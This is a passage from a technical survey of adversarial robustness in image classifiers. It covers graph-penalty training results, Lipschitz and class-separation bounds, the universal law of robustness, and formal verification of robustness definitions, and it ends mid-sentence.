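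To estimate α_lim, they added 100 draws of uniform noise to each of 1,000 training images. As the radius grew, the networks trained with the graph penalty had the smallest slopes. The Parseval networks had lower slopes than the standard ones at large radii, but their curve rose quickly near the training images. These curves have the same weaknesses as the 2019 ones. In particular, the graph penalty discourages the complete separation of classes that cross-entropy rewards, so the lower curve of the networks trained with it may partly reflect less confident outputs.

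The graph penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 1.3 percentage points. It raised accuracy under attack, but that accuracy remained very low. The table gives the results for the main experiments with exact published figures.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under projected-gradient attack | Accuracy on attack images made for the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.1% | 1.2% | – |
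| Parseval | 89.7% | 1.7% | 57.8% |
| Graph penalty | 86.8% | 5.2% | 69.7% |
| Both | 87.2% | 5.6% | 75.4% |

The projected-gradient attack takes 20 steps of 0.002 in the direction that most increases the loss, while keeping every pixel within 0.01 of its original value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit is less than 3 of 255 brightness levels. The attack succeeded against the network with the graph penalty on about 95% of the images, so the penalty gives very little protection against even small worst-case changes.

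### How convincing the attacks are

The single-step fast gradient sign method gave the same ranking, with the combination of the two training methods performing best. DeepFool also gave this ranking, though Lassance and colleagues ran it on only a tenth of the test images to save time. They report that their method increased the median "defense radius", the size of the change DeepFool needs to alter the network's prediction, by 50% over the standard network and 12% over Parseval training. But DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and gradient masking, in which training makes a network's gradients less informative, could also have raised that bound.

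The test for gradient masking was to attack one network with a single gradient step and run the resulting images through the others. The last column of the table gives the results for images made against the standard network. The networks with the graph penalty were much more robust to these images than the Parseval network, so their advantage doesn't come only from their own gradients being misleading.

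Lassance and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the improvements. That conclusion is too strong, because a single-step attack made for a different network is weak. Images made to attack the combined network were less effective against the standard network, which classified 72.5% of them correctly, compared with about 61% of those made to attack either of the other two networks. This could mean that the combined network relies on different features, but masked gradients would produce the same pattern.

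This evaluation is limited by current standards. Researchers now generally expect attacks with more steps and several random starting points, at least one attack that needs no gradients, and an attack adapted to the defence. They also count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. A stronger evaluation could only lower the 5.2%, so it wouldn't change the conclusion about worst-case changes, but it could change the ranking of the four networks.

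The penalty also adds little to adversarial training. Lassance and colleagues trained networks on images altered by projected gradient descent, with changes of up to 8/255, about three times the limit in the table. Accuracy under a 20-step attack of that size was 32.8% without the graph penalty and 33.7% with it, and accuracy on unaltered images was 76.4% in both cases. The gain of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. However, adversarial training took 7.8 times as long per pass through the data as standard training, compared with 1.7 times for the graph penalty.

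### Dropped activations and 5-bit weights

The penalty helped more against errors inside the network. Lassance and colleagues simulated faulty memory by setting each intermediate value to zero with a probability of 25% or 40% after every block of layers, and repeated each test 40 times. The networks with the graph penalty kept the highest accuracy. At 40%, the Parseval networks were less accurate than the standard ones.

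The effect was also large after adversarial training. With 40% of the values dropped, accuracy was 35.2% for the adversarially trained networks and 55.6% for those also trained with the penalty. This gain of 20 percentage points is much less likely to be due to chance than the 0.9-point gain under attack.

In another test, the weights were rounded from 32 bits to 5, which cuts memory use by a factor of about six. The networks with the graph penalty again had the highest accuracy. α-robustness doesn't cover changes to the weights, so it doesn't predict this result. It can cover errors in the intermediate values, but losing 40% of them is a very large change, probably well outside any radius within which the slopes are small.

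For implementation defects as a whole, Lassance and colleagues report that median accuracy was 48% higher than for the standard network and 26% higher than for Parseval training. They don't say which test these figures come from, but it was probably not the one with 40% of the values dropped. Parseval training did worse than standard training in that test, so the gain over Parseval should have been the larger of the two.

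Combining the penalty with Parseval training helped against attacks but lowered accuracy in the tests with dropped values and rounded weights. Lassance and colleagues suggest that the methods conflict because Parseval training contracts distances while the graph penalty is meant to preserve them, but they have no theory to support this.

### Other datasets and later work

On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy under the single-step attack from 20.5% to 23.0%, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 79.4%, so the method does not always reduce it as it did on CIFAR-10. Rosar Kos Lassance also reports that on a version of ImageNet reduced to 32×32 pixels, with 15% of the intermediate values dropped, the penalty raised accuracy from 2.3% to 7.0%. Calling this a threefold improvement could mislead, because the network still gets 93%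 of the images wrong.

All these results come from the group that designed the penalty. The group also used similarity graphs in other ways, including a method described by Rosar Kos Lassance that replaces cross-entropy with a loss that minimises the similarity between outputs of different classes. Laplacian networks instead limit how much that similarity changes between layers. On CIFAR-10, the similarity-minimising loss gave a test error of about 5.5%, compared with 5.1% for cross-entropy.

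In another method, a small network learns to reproduce the similarity graphs of a larger one. A network with 27% of the larger one's parameters had a CIFAR-10 error of 9.7% when trained this way and 10.3% when trained alone. This extends the use of similarity graphs to compression but does not test whether the original penalty makes networks robust.

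## How smooth an accurate classifier can be

If a classifier gives very different scores to two nearby points of different classes, its scores must change quickly between them. Suppose the points are a distance d apart, and one class's score is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second. The score changes by 1 over a distance of d, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1/d. If d = 0.25, the constant is at least 4.

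This limits the scores, not accuracy. With two classes whose scores add up to 1, a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the decision, and over a distance of d = 0.25 that takes a slope of only 0.8. Rescaling the scores can't change the distances to the decision boundary, though. The line segment between two correctly classified points of different classes must cross the boundary, so if the points are d apart, their distances to it add up to at most d, and at least one is at most d/2, here 0.125.

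α-robustness limits the slope only within a radius r of each training point. If d is less than 2r, the midpoint of the pair lies within r of both points. The score can then change by at most αd/2 between each point and the midpoint, so a total change of 1 again requires α ≥ 1/d. If d is 2r or more, the pair imposes no limit, so the nearest-neighbour classifier can reach α = 0 at radii up to half the class separation. At larger radii, its jumps make it steep. For training points at 0 and 1, its α_lim was 2, whereas a score that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 has α_lim = 1 at every radius.

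Lassance and colleagues counted the pairs of training images that conflict with a given slope limit, using the L-infinity norm and target scores of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The conflicts disappeared only when the limit was above about 4, which means the closest pairs are about 0.25 apart. When they counted only pairs closer than a chosen distance, the number fell very quickly as that distance shrank and was negligible at 0.3, which corresponds to r = 0.15. They conclude that a robust function can be compatible with almost all pairs, but α_lim is a maximum, so one remaining pair is enough to determine it.

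They also use these conflicts to explain why the L2-nonexpansive network misclassified 20.9% of unaltered images, compared with 11.9% for the standard network. This explanation is doubtful because the conflicts arise from requiring scores of exactly 0 and 1, which correct decisions don't need. The network also limits slopes in the L2 norm, where images are at least as far apart as in L-infinity.

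### A classifier as smooth as the data allow

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that well-separated classes always permit an accurate and smooth classifier. (This is a different team from the one that studied boundary thickness.) They call a data distribution r-separated if any two points of different classes are at least 2r apart. Let X_i be the set of all inputs that belong to class i, and define

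f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of X_i) / r

The classifier picks the class with the smallest f_i(x), which is the class nearest to x.

Moving x by δ changes its distance to any fixed set by at most ‖δ‖, so each f_i changes by at most ‖δ‖/r. At a point x of class y, the score f_y(x) is 0 and every other score is at least 2r/r = 2. A change smaller than r moves each score by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1, the other scores stay above 1, and y still has the smallest score. The classifier therefore labels every point of the distribution correctly, even after any change smaller than r. The published theorem also includes changes of size exactly r, where two classes can tie.

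Suppose one class is the point 0 on a line and the other is the point 0.25, so r = 0.125. At 0 the scores are 0 and 2, at 0.1 they are 0.8 and 1.2, and at 0.125 both are 1.

A small variation shows that the slope bound from the closest pair is exact. Let d be the class separation and give class i the score

F_i(x) = the larger of 0 and 1 − (distance from x to X_i) / d

with the highest score winning. A point of class i gets a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class, since those are at least d away. No score is ever steeper than 1/d. So the class separation alone determines how small the Lipschitz constant of each score can be when the scores must be exactly 0 and 1.

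### How far apart real images are

Yang and colleagues computed exact nearest-neighbour distances in four image collections to check whether the theorem applies to real data. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine classes. All distances are in the L-infinity norm, and the last column is 1/d for the training images.

| Data | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest possible slope for 0–1 scores |
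|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 4.7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 10.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 5.6 |

The theorem requires a separation of at least twice the attack radius, and all four datasets have more than that. For the CIFAR-10 training images, the theorem would apply up to a radius of 0.106, or about 27 of 255 brightness levels.

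The last two rows leave out a few examples. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images. One image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. The distance between the copies is zero, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong, however steeply its output changes. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs and two other very noisy images.

Separation is easy to achieve in the L-infinity norm, because two images that differ by 0.212 in a single pixel are at least 0.212 apart, even if every other pixel is the same. The figures also describe only samples, so closer pairs could turn up with more images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove the underlying distributions are separated.

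### Slopes of trained networks

Yang and colleagues then measured the local slopes of networks trained in different ways. Like Tholeti and Kalyani, they searched for the steepest change around each test image, here within the attack radius, and averaged the results. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 networks. TRADES is a training method that penalises the largest difference between the scores for an image and for a nearby altered copy. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The attack takes ten gradient steps within a radius of 0.031. Each accuracy on attacked training images is the accuracy on attacked test images plus the published gap between the two.

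| Training | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked test images | Average local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| The same with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

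The more robust networks were generally smoother, but slope alone doesn't explain their robustness. The gradient penalty and adversarial training gave almost the same average slope, yet the adversarially trained network classified twice as many attacked images correctly. The slopes also aren't divided by the score gap, so they depend on the scale of the scores.

On MNIST, how much accuracy a network lost when it was made smoother depended on its size. In a small network, the strongest TRADES penalty reduced the slope from 67 to 2.9 and accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%. In a larger one, it reduced the slope from 23 to 1.4 while accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. These are single training runs, but a loss of 1.7 percentage points on 10,000 images is probably too large to be due to chance.

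### From existence to training

The classifier in the theorem measures distances to X_i, the set of all inputs of class i. Knowing those sets would already solve the classification problem. A training algorithm has only examples from them, and replacing the full sets with these examples gives the nearest-neighbour classifier.

How well this works on a new image depends on the distance a to the nearest training image of the correct class and the distance b to the nearest one of any other class. The decision is right if a < b, and then no change smaller than (b − a)/2 can alter it. The measured separation on CIFAR-10 implies that b is at least 0.22, but it does not limit a. If b is 0.22 and a is 0.3, the classifier gets the image wrong even without a perturbation.

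The trained networks have the same difficulty with new images. The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93.5% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network correctly classified 100.00% of the unaltered test images and 99.99% of the attacked ones. So a standard architecture can represent a function that is robust and accurate on these images, and ordinary training can find it if given the labels, but has no way to infer the right function elsewhere.

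Yang and colleagues blame current training methods and recommend better tools for generalisation, such as dropout. In the table, dropout narrowed the accuracy gap between attacked training and test images from 43 to 26 percentage points, but mostly because accuracy fell 12 points on the training images. It rose only 4 points on the test images. The benefit was clearer on SVHN, where, with a weaker TRADES penalty, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

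The same gap could be due to too few training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) cites a 2018 theoretical result on classes with Gaussian distributions, where L-infinity robustness requires more examples than ordinary accuracy by a factor of order √d, with d the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input dimensions, so √d is about 55, although the result may not carry over to photographs, which aren't Gaussian.

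Adding perturbed examples to the training set can increase the error on unaltered inputs, even when the best predictor has zero error on both unaltered and perturbed inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear regression. An existence theorem can't rule it out, because the theorem places no condition on how the algorithm chooses among functions that fit the examples.

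### Noisy features and labels

The classes can also overlap in the distribution itself. Yang and colleagues discuss an example from Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in which one feature equals the label, 1 or −1, except for occasional errors. The many other features are Gaussian, with mean r for one class and −r for the other.

Suppose the first feature is wrong 5% of the time, and there are 3,000 others with r = 0.05 and standard deviation 1. Averaging the 3,000 weak features gives the right class about 99.7% of the time. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.1 can swap the weak features' means for the two classes, which reduces accuracy to about 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Any classifier that does much better than 95% without the attack has to rely on the weak features, so in this example there is a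 trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution isn't r-separated, because its Gaussian tails overlap, but that real images are r-separated. Their measurements can't establish the claim about images. In a sample of tens of thousands of points from this distribution, any two points would almost certainly be more than 3 apart in the L-infinity norm, because at least one of the 3,000 features would differ by that much. The sample would easily pass the separation test for a radius of 0.1, even though the distribution still has the trade-off. Passing the test shows that a robust classifier exists for the sample, but one may not exist for the distribution.

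Errors in the training labels also make a classifier steeper when it fits them. If a mislabelled image lies 0.05 from a correctly labelled one, scoring one 0 and the other 1 takes a slope of at least 20 somewhere between them. A network that fits all its training labels has to fit every such error.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy labels smoothly requires a large model. Let n be the number of training examples, d the input dimension and p the number of parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known. With high probability, every function in the model class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies

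Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithmic factors

With as many parameters p as examples n, the bound is of order √d, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. It falls to a constant only when p reaches nd, which is about 47 million for MNIST's 60,000 training images.

The theorem makes three main assumptions. The labels must contain noise, so σ² > 0. The parameters must have limited size, and small changes to them must have a limited effect on the outputs. And the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average M:

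probability that |f(x) − M| ≥ t is at most 2 · exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

Here c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition when scaled to a length of about 1.

The proof uses a counting argument. If n inputs have random labels of 1 and −1, a fixed function f fits them only if it is near 1 on about half of the inputs and near −1 on the rest. By isoperimetry, f takes at least one of these values with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²) per input. The probability that f fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. Among N candidate functions, one is likely to fit only if log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves like a finite collection with log N of order p, so p must be at least about nd/L².

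About nd parameters are also enough. One construction places a smooth bump at each training input, with the label as its height, and adds up the bumps. It stores every input and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. The distance-based classifiers above also need to store the training set.

The law depends on each of its assumptions. Without noise, the model class might contain a small, smooth function that fits everything, such as a linear one. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law also does not apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level. If parameters can be arbitrarily large, one number can encode an entire list of functions, so the parameter count is a poor measure of the model class's size. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network in which this happens. They leave open whether the law holds for two-layer networks with weights of any size, which is the subject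 of *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026). *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to functions with several outputs, such as a classifier that scores many classes.

Without isoperimetry, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant may be much weaker. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a bound of order n^(1/d) for general distributions on a bounded region. Close pairs alone would give roughly the same bound, since n points in d dimensions can all be about n^(−1/d) apart. For n = 60,000, n^(1/d) is about 245 in two dimensions and 1.01 in 784.

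Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments on real images, but call the comparison highly speculative. They assume that MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, so the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments they cite, accuracy under attack jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. But they also mention an estimate of 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet, which with 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, within the range of those networks. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which is not well known.

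The law limits the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's scores, which depends on the scale of those scores. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the Lipschitz constant with the average boundary distance. They assume isoperimetry, a finite class of classifiers, and that even the best classifier in the class has some error. Any classifier whose training error is substantially below that best error rate then has an average boundary distance of at most order √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. A large average boundary distance therefore again requires about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had both larger boundary distances and higher test accuracy.

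### The trade-off in recent work

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) dispute that robustness and accuracy are incompatible when the classifier can have any shape. They compare the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs, with the classifier that performs best against an adversary with budget ε. The Hausdorff distance between the two, which measures how far apart their shapes are at the worst place, is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. So a small adversarial budget moves the optimal boundary only a little. This result also concerns the best possible classifier, which training may not find.

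Robustness and accuracy can also conflict because of how robustness is defined. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* points out that making decisions more stable can lower accuracy on perturbed inputs if the classifier is usually wrong. For example, if a two-class classifier is 40% accurate, a perturbation that flips every decision raises its accuracy to 60%.

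In practice, robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 published robust models with ordinary models. Among models designed to resist L-infinity attacks that had an ordinary counterpart with exactly the same architecture, the average loss of accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Even when approximate architecture matches were included, only two models did better than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary models trained with the original recipes instead of later, improved ones, which makes the loss look smaller.

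The two accuracies have nevertheless risen together. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The 2020 TRADES network with dropout reached 84.7% and 52.3% at nearly the same radius and against a weaker attack. The larger loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 could come from a shortage of data, since that dataset has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. It could also come from classes that lie closer together.

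## Four robustness definitions compared by a verifier

An attack can miss a harmful change. A verifier is a program that instead tries either to prove that a condition on a network's scores holds throughout a region of inputs or to find an input that violates it. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) used the verifier Marabou to compare four definitions of robustness on the same small networks.

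Each definition concerns a data point x with correct class y, and must hold for every input x′ within distance ε of x:

Classification robustness, CR(ε): the network assigns x′ to class y

Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η): F_y(x′) > η

Standard robustness, SR(ε, b): ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ b

Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L): ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

CR depends on the correct class, so a network fails it at every image it misclassifies. SR and LR compare the network's scores only with its own scores at x, so a network can satisfy both while misclassifying x. Casadio and colleagues prefer definitions that keep robustness separate from accuracy. SCR adapts CR for gradient-based training. CR's condition that class y has the highest score is either true or false, so it provides no gradient. An earlier training method called DL2 therefore replaced it with a threshold on the correct class's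 score, η = 0.52.

### Which property implies which

LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL), because ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε. The converse is false. For example, a score that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first 0.01 of distance from x and then stays at 1 satisfies SR(0.1, 1), but its slope of 100 violates LR(0.1, 10). It would satisfy LR with a larger L, and every ReLU network satisfies LR for some L because its Lipschitz constant is finite. Other functions may not satisfy LR for any L. The score √‖x′ − x‖ satisfies SR(0.01, 0.1), but its ratio to the distance grows without limit near x.

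SCR implies CR if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, because the correct class then has more than half of the total. With η = 0.4, the correct class could score 0.42 while another scores 0.45, which satisfies SCR but not CR. CR doesn't imply SCR either. A ten-class network might give the correct class 0.4 and the others about 0.07 each throughout the ball, which satisfies CR but not SCR with η = 0.52.

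Neither SR nor CR implies the other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7 to which a network assigns a probability of 51%. If a small change to the image raises this to 91%, the decision stays the same, so CR holds, but SR fails for any b below 0.4. If the change instead lowers it to 49% and the network now answers 9, CR fails, but SR holds even for b = 0.02. They argue that SR gives the better result in both cases, since an ambiguous image should be allowed to change class. This is reasonable if people read the probabilities, but less so if a machine acts on the decision alone.

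SR protects the decision when the score gap at x is large enough. The gap must exceed 2b in the L-infinity norm and √2·b in the L2 norm, the same factors as in the guarantee based on the Lipschitz constant. In the L-infinity norm, the 7 at 51% has a gap of about 0.02, so b must be below about 0.01 to protect it. A 7 at 85% has a gap of at least 0.70, so any b below 0.35 is enough. CR also requires the network to classify x correctly. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) includes this requirement in its bound by giving misclassified inputs a radius of zero.

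### α-robustness and pairs of inputs

A continuous score function is α-robust over R at radius r exactly when LR(r, α) holds at every point of R. So α_lim(r) is the smallest L for which the Lipschitz property holds at every point of R.

Both definitions compare nearby inputs only with a data point, not with each other. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, gives an extreme example. Let f(x) be x if x is rational and 0 if it is irrational. Then |f(x′) − f(0)| is at most |x′|, so LR(ε, 1) holds at 0 for every ε. But f is discontinuous everywhere else. For example, f(0.5) = 0.5, but f is 0 at irrational numbers arbitrarily close to 0.5.

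A ReLU network can't compute this function, but it can have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a score stays at 0 up to distance 0.9 from x and then rises to 1 at distance 1. The slope measured from x is never more than 1, but the slope between two points on the rise is 10. The pointwise condition therefore doesn't limit how much the scores of two altered copies of x can differ.

In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue treat conditions on pairs of inputs as a separate kind of specification, because a single run of the network can't violate them. A verifier can handle them by analysing two copies of the network side by side. When x is fixed, F(x) is a list of constants, so one copy is enough.

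CR makes little sense as a requirement on every input, since some inputs lie on the boundary. Wurm nevertheless gives an example of a function that satisfies it. The function's two class scores tie from −1/2 to 1/2, class 1 scores higher to the right of this strip, and class 2 scores higher to the left. If a tie counts as either class, every interval of radius 1/2 fits within a single class. (Wurm gives the radius as 1, but the interval from −1 to 1 contains points that belong only to class 1 and points that belong only to class 2.) The abstaining classifiers of Leino and colleagues create a similar strip on purpose.

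### Proof, attack and random sampling

Casadio and colleagues score each property in three ways. Constraint satisfaction is the share of data points at which the property holds throughout the ball, which only a verifier can establish. Constraint security is the share of data points at which an attack finds no violation. Constraint accuracy is the average share of random points in the ball that satisfy the property.

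Constraint satisfaction can't exceed constraint security, because a property that holds throughout the ball also holds at any point the attack finds. For the same reason, it can't exceed the measure based on random points, apart from sampling error. Either of the two sampled measures can be higher, but in practice random sampling gives much higher figures than the attack. In the 2021 experiments, random sampling gave 100% for SR and over 98% for SCR, so Casadio and colleagues left it out of their comparisons.

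In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) tested SR on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and b = 0.05. An ordinary network satisfied the property at 85.64% of random points but at only 0.49% of adversarially chosen points. Training with a DL2 penalty raised these figures to 98.08% and 92.38%, while accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%.

### The networks and the verifier's results

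The 2021 study used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, and a reduced version of GTSRB, a set of images of German traffic signs, with ten classes of 48×48 greyscale images. For each dataset, Casadio and colleagues trained one network with cross-entropy alone and three with an added penalty for violating SCR, SR or LR. They set ε = 0.1, b = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52, and measured distances in the L-infinity norm.

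Each network had one hidden layer of 30 ReLU units. Marabou couldn't handle softmax, so the experiment used raw scores, clipped at −100 and 100. Marabou checked each property on 200 test images per dataset, and the table shows the percentage at which it held.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST: CR | SR | LR | GTSRB: CR | SR | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
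| With SCR penalty | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| With SR penalty | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| With LR penalty | 34.0 | 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

The Lipschitz-trained network satisfied SR on every Fashion-MNIST image and LR on none. This is possible because LR(0.1, 10) implies SR(0.1, 1), which is ten times stricter than the tested SR bound of b = 10. For example, a score that moves by 5 at distance 0.1 passes the SR test, but its slope of 50 fails LR.

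LR must also hold at tiny distances, where a ReLU network is usually linear. There, it limits the sum of each score's absolute slopes over all 784 pixels to 10, or about 0.013 per pixel on average. If all the zeros are real violations, α_lim(0.1) was above 10 for all eight networks, even over a single test image. But Casadio and colleagues describe LR as not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so some of the zeros may be cases where the solver found no proof.

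The constants also explain why SR at 100% came with CR at only 34%. With b = 10, SR guarantees an unchanged decision only if the score gap exceeds 20. After softmax, a gap of 20 makes the winning class about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up. Satisfying SR is therefore very weak evidence that the decision is stable. On the traffic signs, the Lipschitz-trained network satisfied SR on 97% of images but CR on only 4.5%. Misclassified images also fail CR, but they probably account for only a small part of the difference, since versions of the Lipschitz-trained networks with 100 hidden units had test accuracies of 86.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 93.1% on GTSRB.

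Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps a network satisfy a weaker one. The table is consistent with this, but the LR penalty was also much stricter than the SR penalty, so the advantage may come from the constant rather than the form of the property. Training with SR at b = 1 would have been a fairer comparison. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict that the Lipschitz-trained network would lead in CR. Plausibly, the penalty reduced the slopes while cross-entropy still rewarded large gaps.

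The SCR penalty barely helped, even though SCR is supposed to imply CR. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain was 0.5 percentage points. The threshold of 0.52 makes sense for probabilities, but if the penalty used raw scores, the correct class could meet the threshold with a score of 5 and still lose to a class that scored 7.

Training methods may rank differently in larger networks. Compared with ordinary training, adding randomly altered copies of the training images made the small networks less robust under attack but made an 18-layer convolutional network more robust.

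Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding CR and SCR where possible, because both can require a constant decision around ambiguous images. That is a fair objection to using them as training targets. But in evaluation, CR was the only one of the four definitions that showed how easily decisions on traffic signs could change while the scores stayed within their permitted range.

### Why verification is hard

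Brau and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a given radius is safe, from certification, which returns a radius that is safe by construction. Complete verification always reaches a correct yes or no, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The obstacle, as with the exact Lipschitz constant, is the number of on-off patterns of the ReLU units. Much current work therefore uses incomplete verifiers, which may fail to prove a true property.

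Wurm proves that checking CR, SR or LR for ReLU networks in the L-infinity norm is co-NP-complete. Given a list of which units are on and which output condition fails, an efficient algorithm can find an input that violates the property. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find such a list in general. If the network has no nonlinear activations, all three properties can be checked efficiently.

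The hardness proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle has n clauses, each listing three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the task is to decide whether some true-or-false setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Wurm's network has one input per variable, with 1 for true, 0 for false and 1/2 for undecided. Each clause adds between 0 and 1 to the output. The output is 0 when every input is 1/2. It reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise never exceeds n − 1.

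Subtracting n − 1 and applying another ReLU gives an output that stays at 0 if there is no solution and reaches 1 if there is one. Checking SR with b = 1/2, or LR with L = 1, within 1/2 of the central point would therefore solve the puzzle. For CR, one can add a rival class with a constant score of 1/2 and check whether it always wins. Wurm's proof for LR omits the subtraction and assumes that the output grows linearly from the centre. This assumption fails when several conditions of a clause hold at once, because that clause reaches its maximum early. Including the subtraction and the additional ReLU repairs the proof.

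A tool that checks CR can also check SR on a modified network. The new network outputs every difference F_i(x′) − F_i(x), the negative of each difference, and the constant b. The constant is the largest output throughout the ball exactly when no original score changes by more than b.

These results depend on the norm. Under the L2 norm the conditions are no longer linear, so Wurm's proof that a violation is easy to confirm doesn't apply. Wurm leaves open whether checking LR is co-NP-complete under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes.

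### Drone controllers and other recent uses

SR and LR also apply to networks that output a quantity instead of a class. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a small controller that steers a simulated seed-shaped glider by shifting its centre of mass. They trained one version with a penalty on the steepest slope around each data point and wanted to verify LR. They couldn't put the input distance in the formula with their tools, Marabou and the specification language Vehicle, so they checked instead that the output changed by at most L/ε.

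For ε below 1, this is weaker than LR, which allows a change of at most Lε. At ε = 0.001, it allows a change a million times larger than LR does. The obstacle comes from the tools, because a violation of LR in the L-infinity norm can be written as a list of linear inequalities.

With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 0.01 on the output change, the check succeeded for 17.0% of the training points with the ordinary controller and 23.9% with the penalised one. These figures may not measure robustness, because the published specification compares the output for the altered input with a stored training output. If that stored output is the recorded target instead of the network's own output, a failure may reflect training error. Training error would explain why 3.9% of points failed for the ordinary controller at ε = 0.0001 with a limit of 0.1, which would otherwise require a slope above 1,000.

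Flinkow and colleagues trained controllers for the same glider to satisfy LR with L = 0.3 near the target path. The ordinary controller satisfied it at 57.81% of random points and at none of the points chosen by an attack. Training with their best penalty raised these figures to 100% and 93.75%, but the typical control error grew from about 3% to 18% of the output's range. They note that such penalties provide almost no formal guarantee.

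A proven local slope bound can also establish LR. Xu and Sivaranjani compared their bounds for an ordinary network and one trained to have small slopes, and reported that the bounds were consistent with how often attacks succeeded.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a definition closer to CR, under which the decision must stay the same within a given distance, whether or not it is correct. It derives its certificates from Lipschitz bounds on the differences between class scores. It also uses the verification language Dafny to prove the certifying program correct, which guards against errors in the code as well as in the mathematics.

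### Allowing rare violations

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strict when nobody is attacking the network. They draw two inputs x and x′ at random from the input distribution and require

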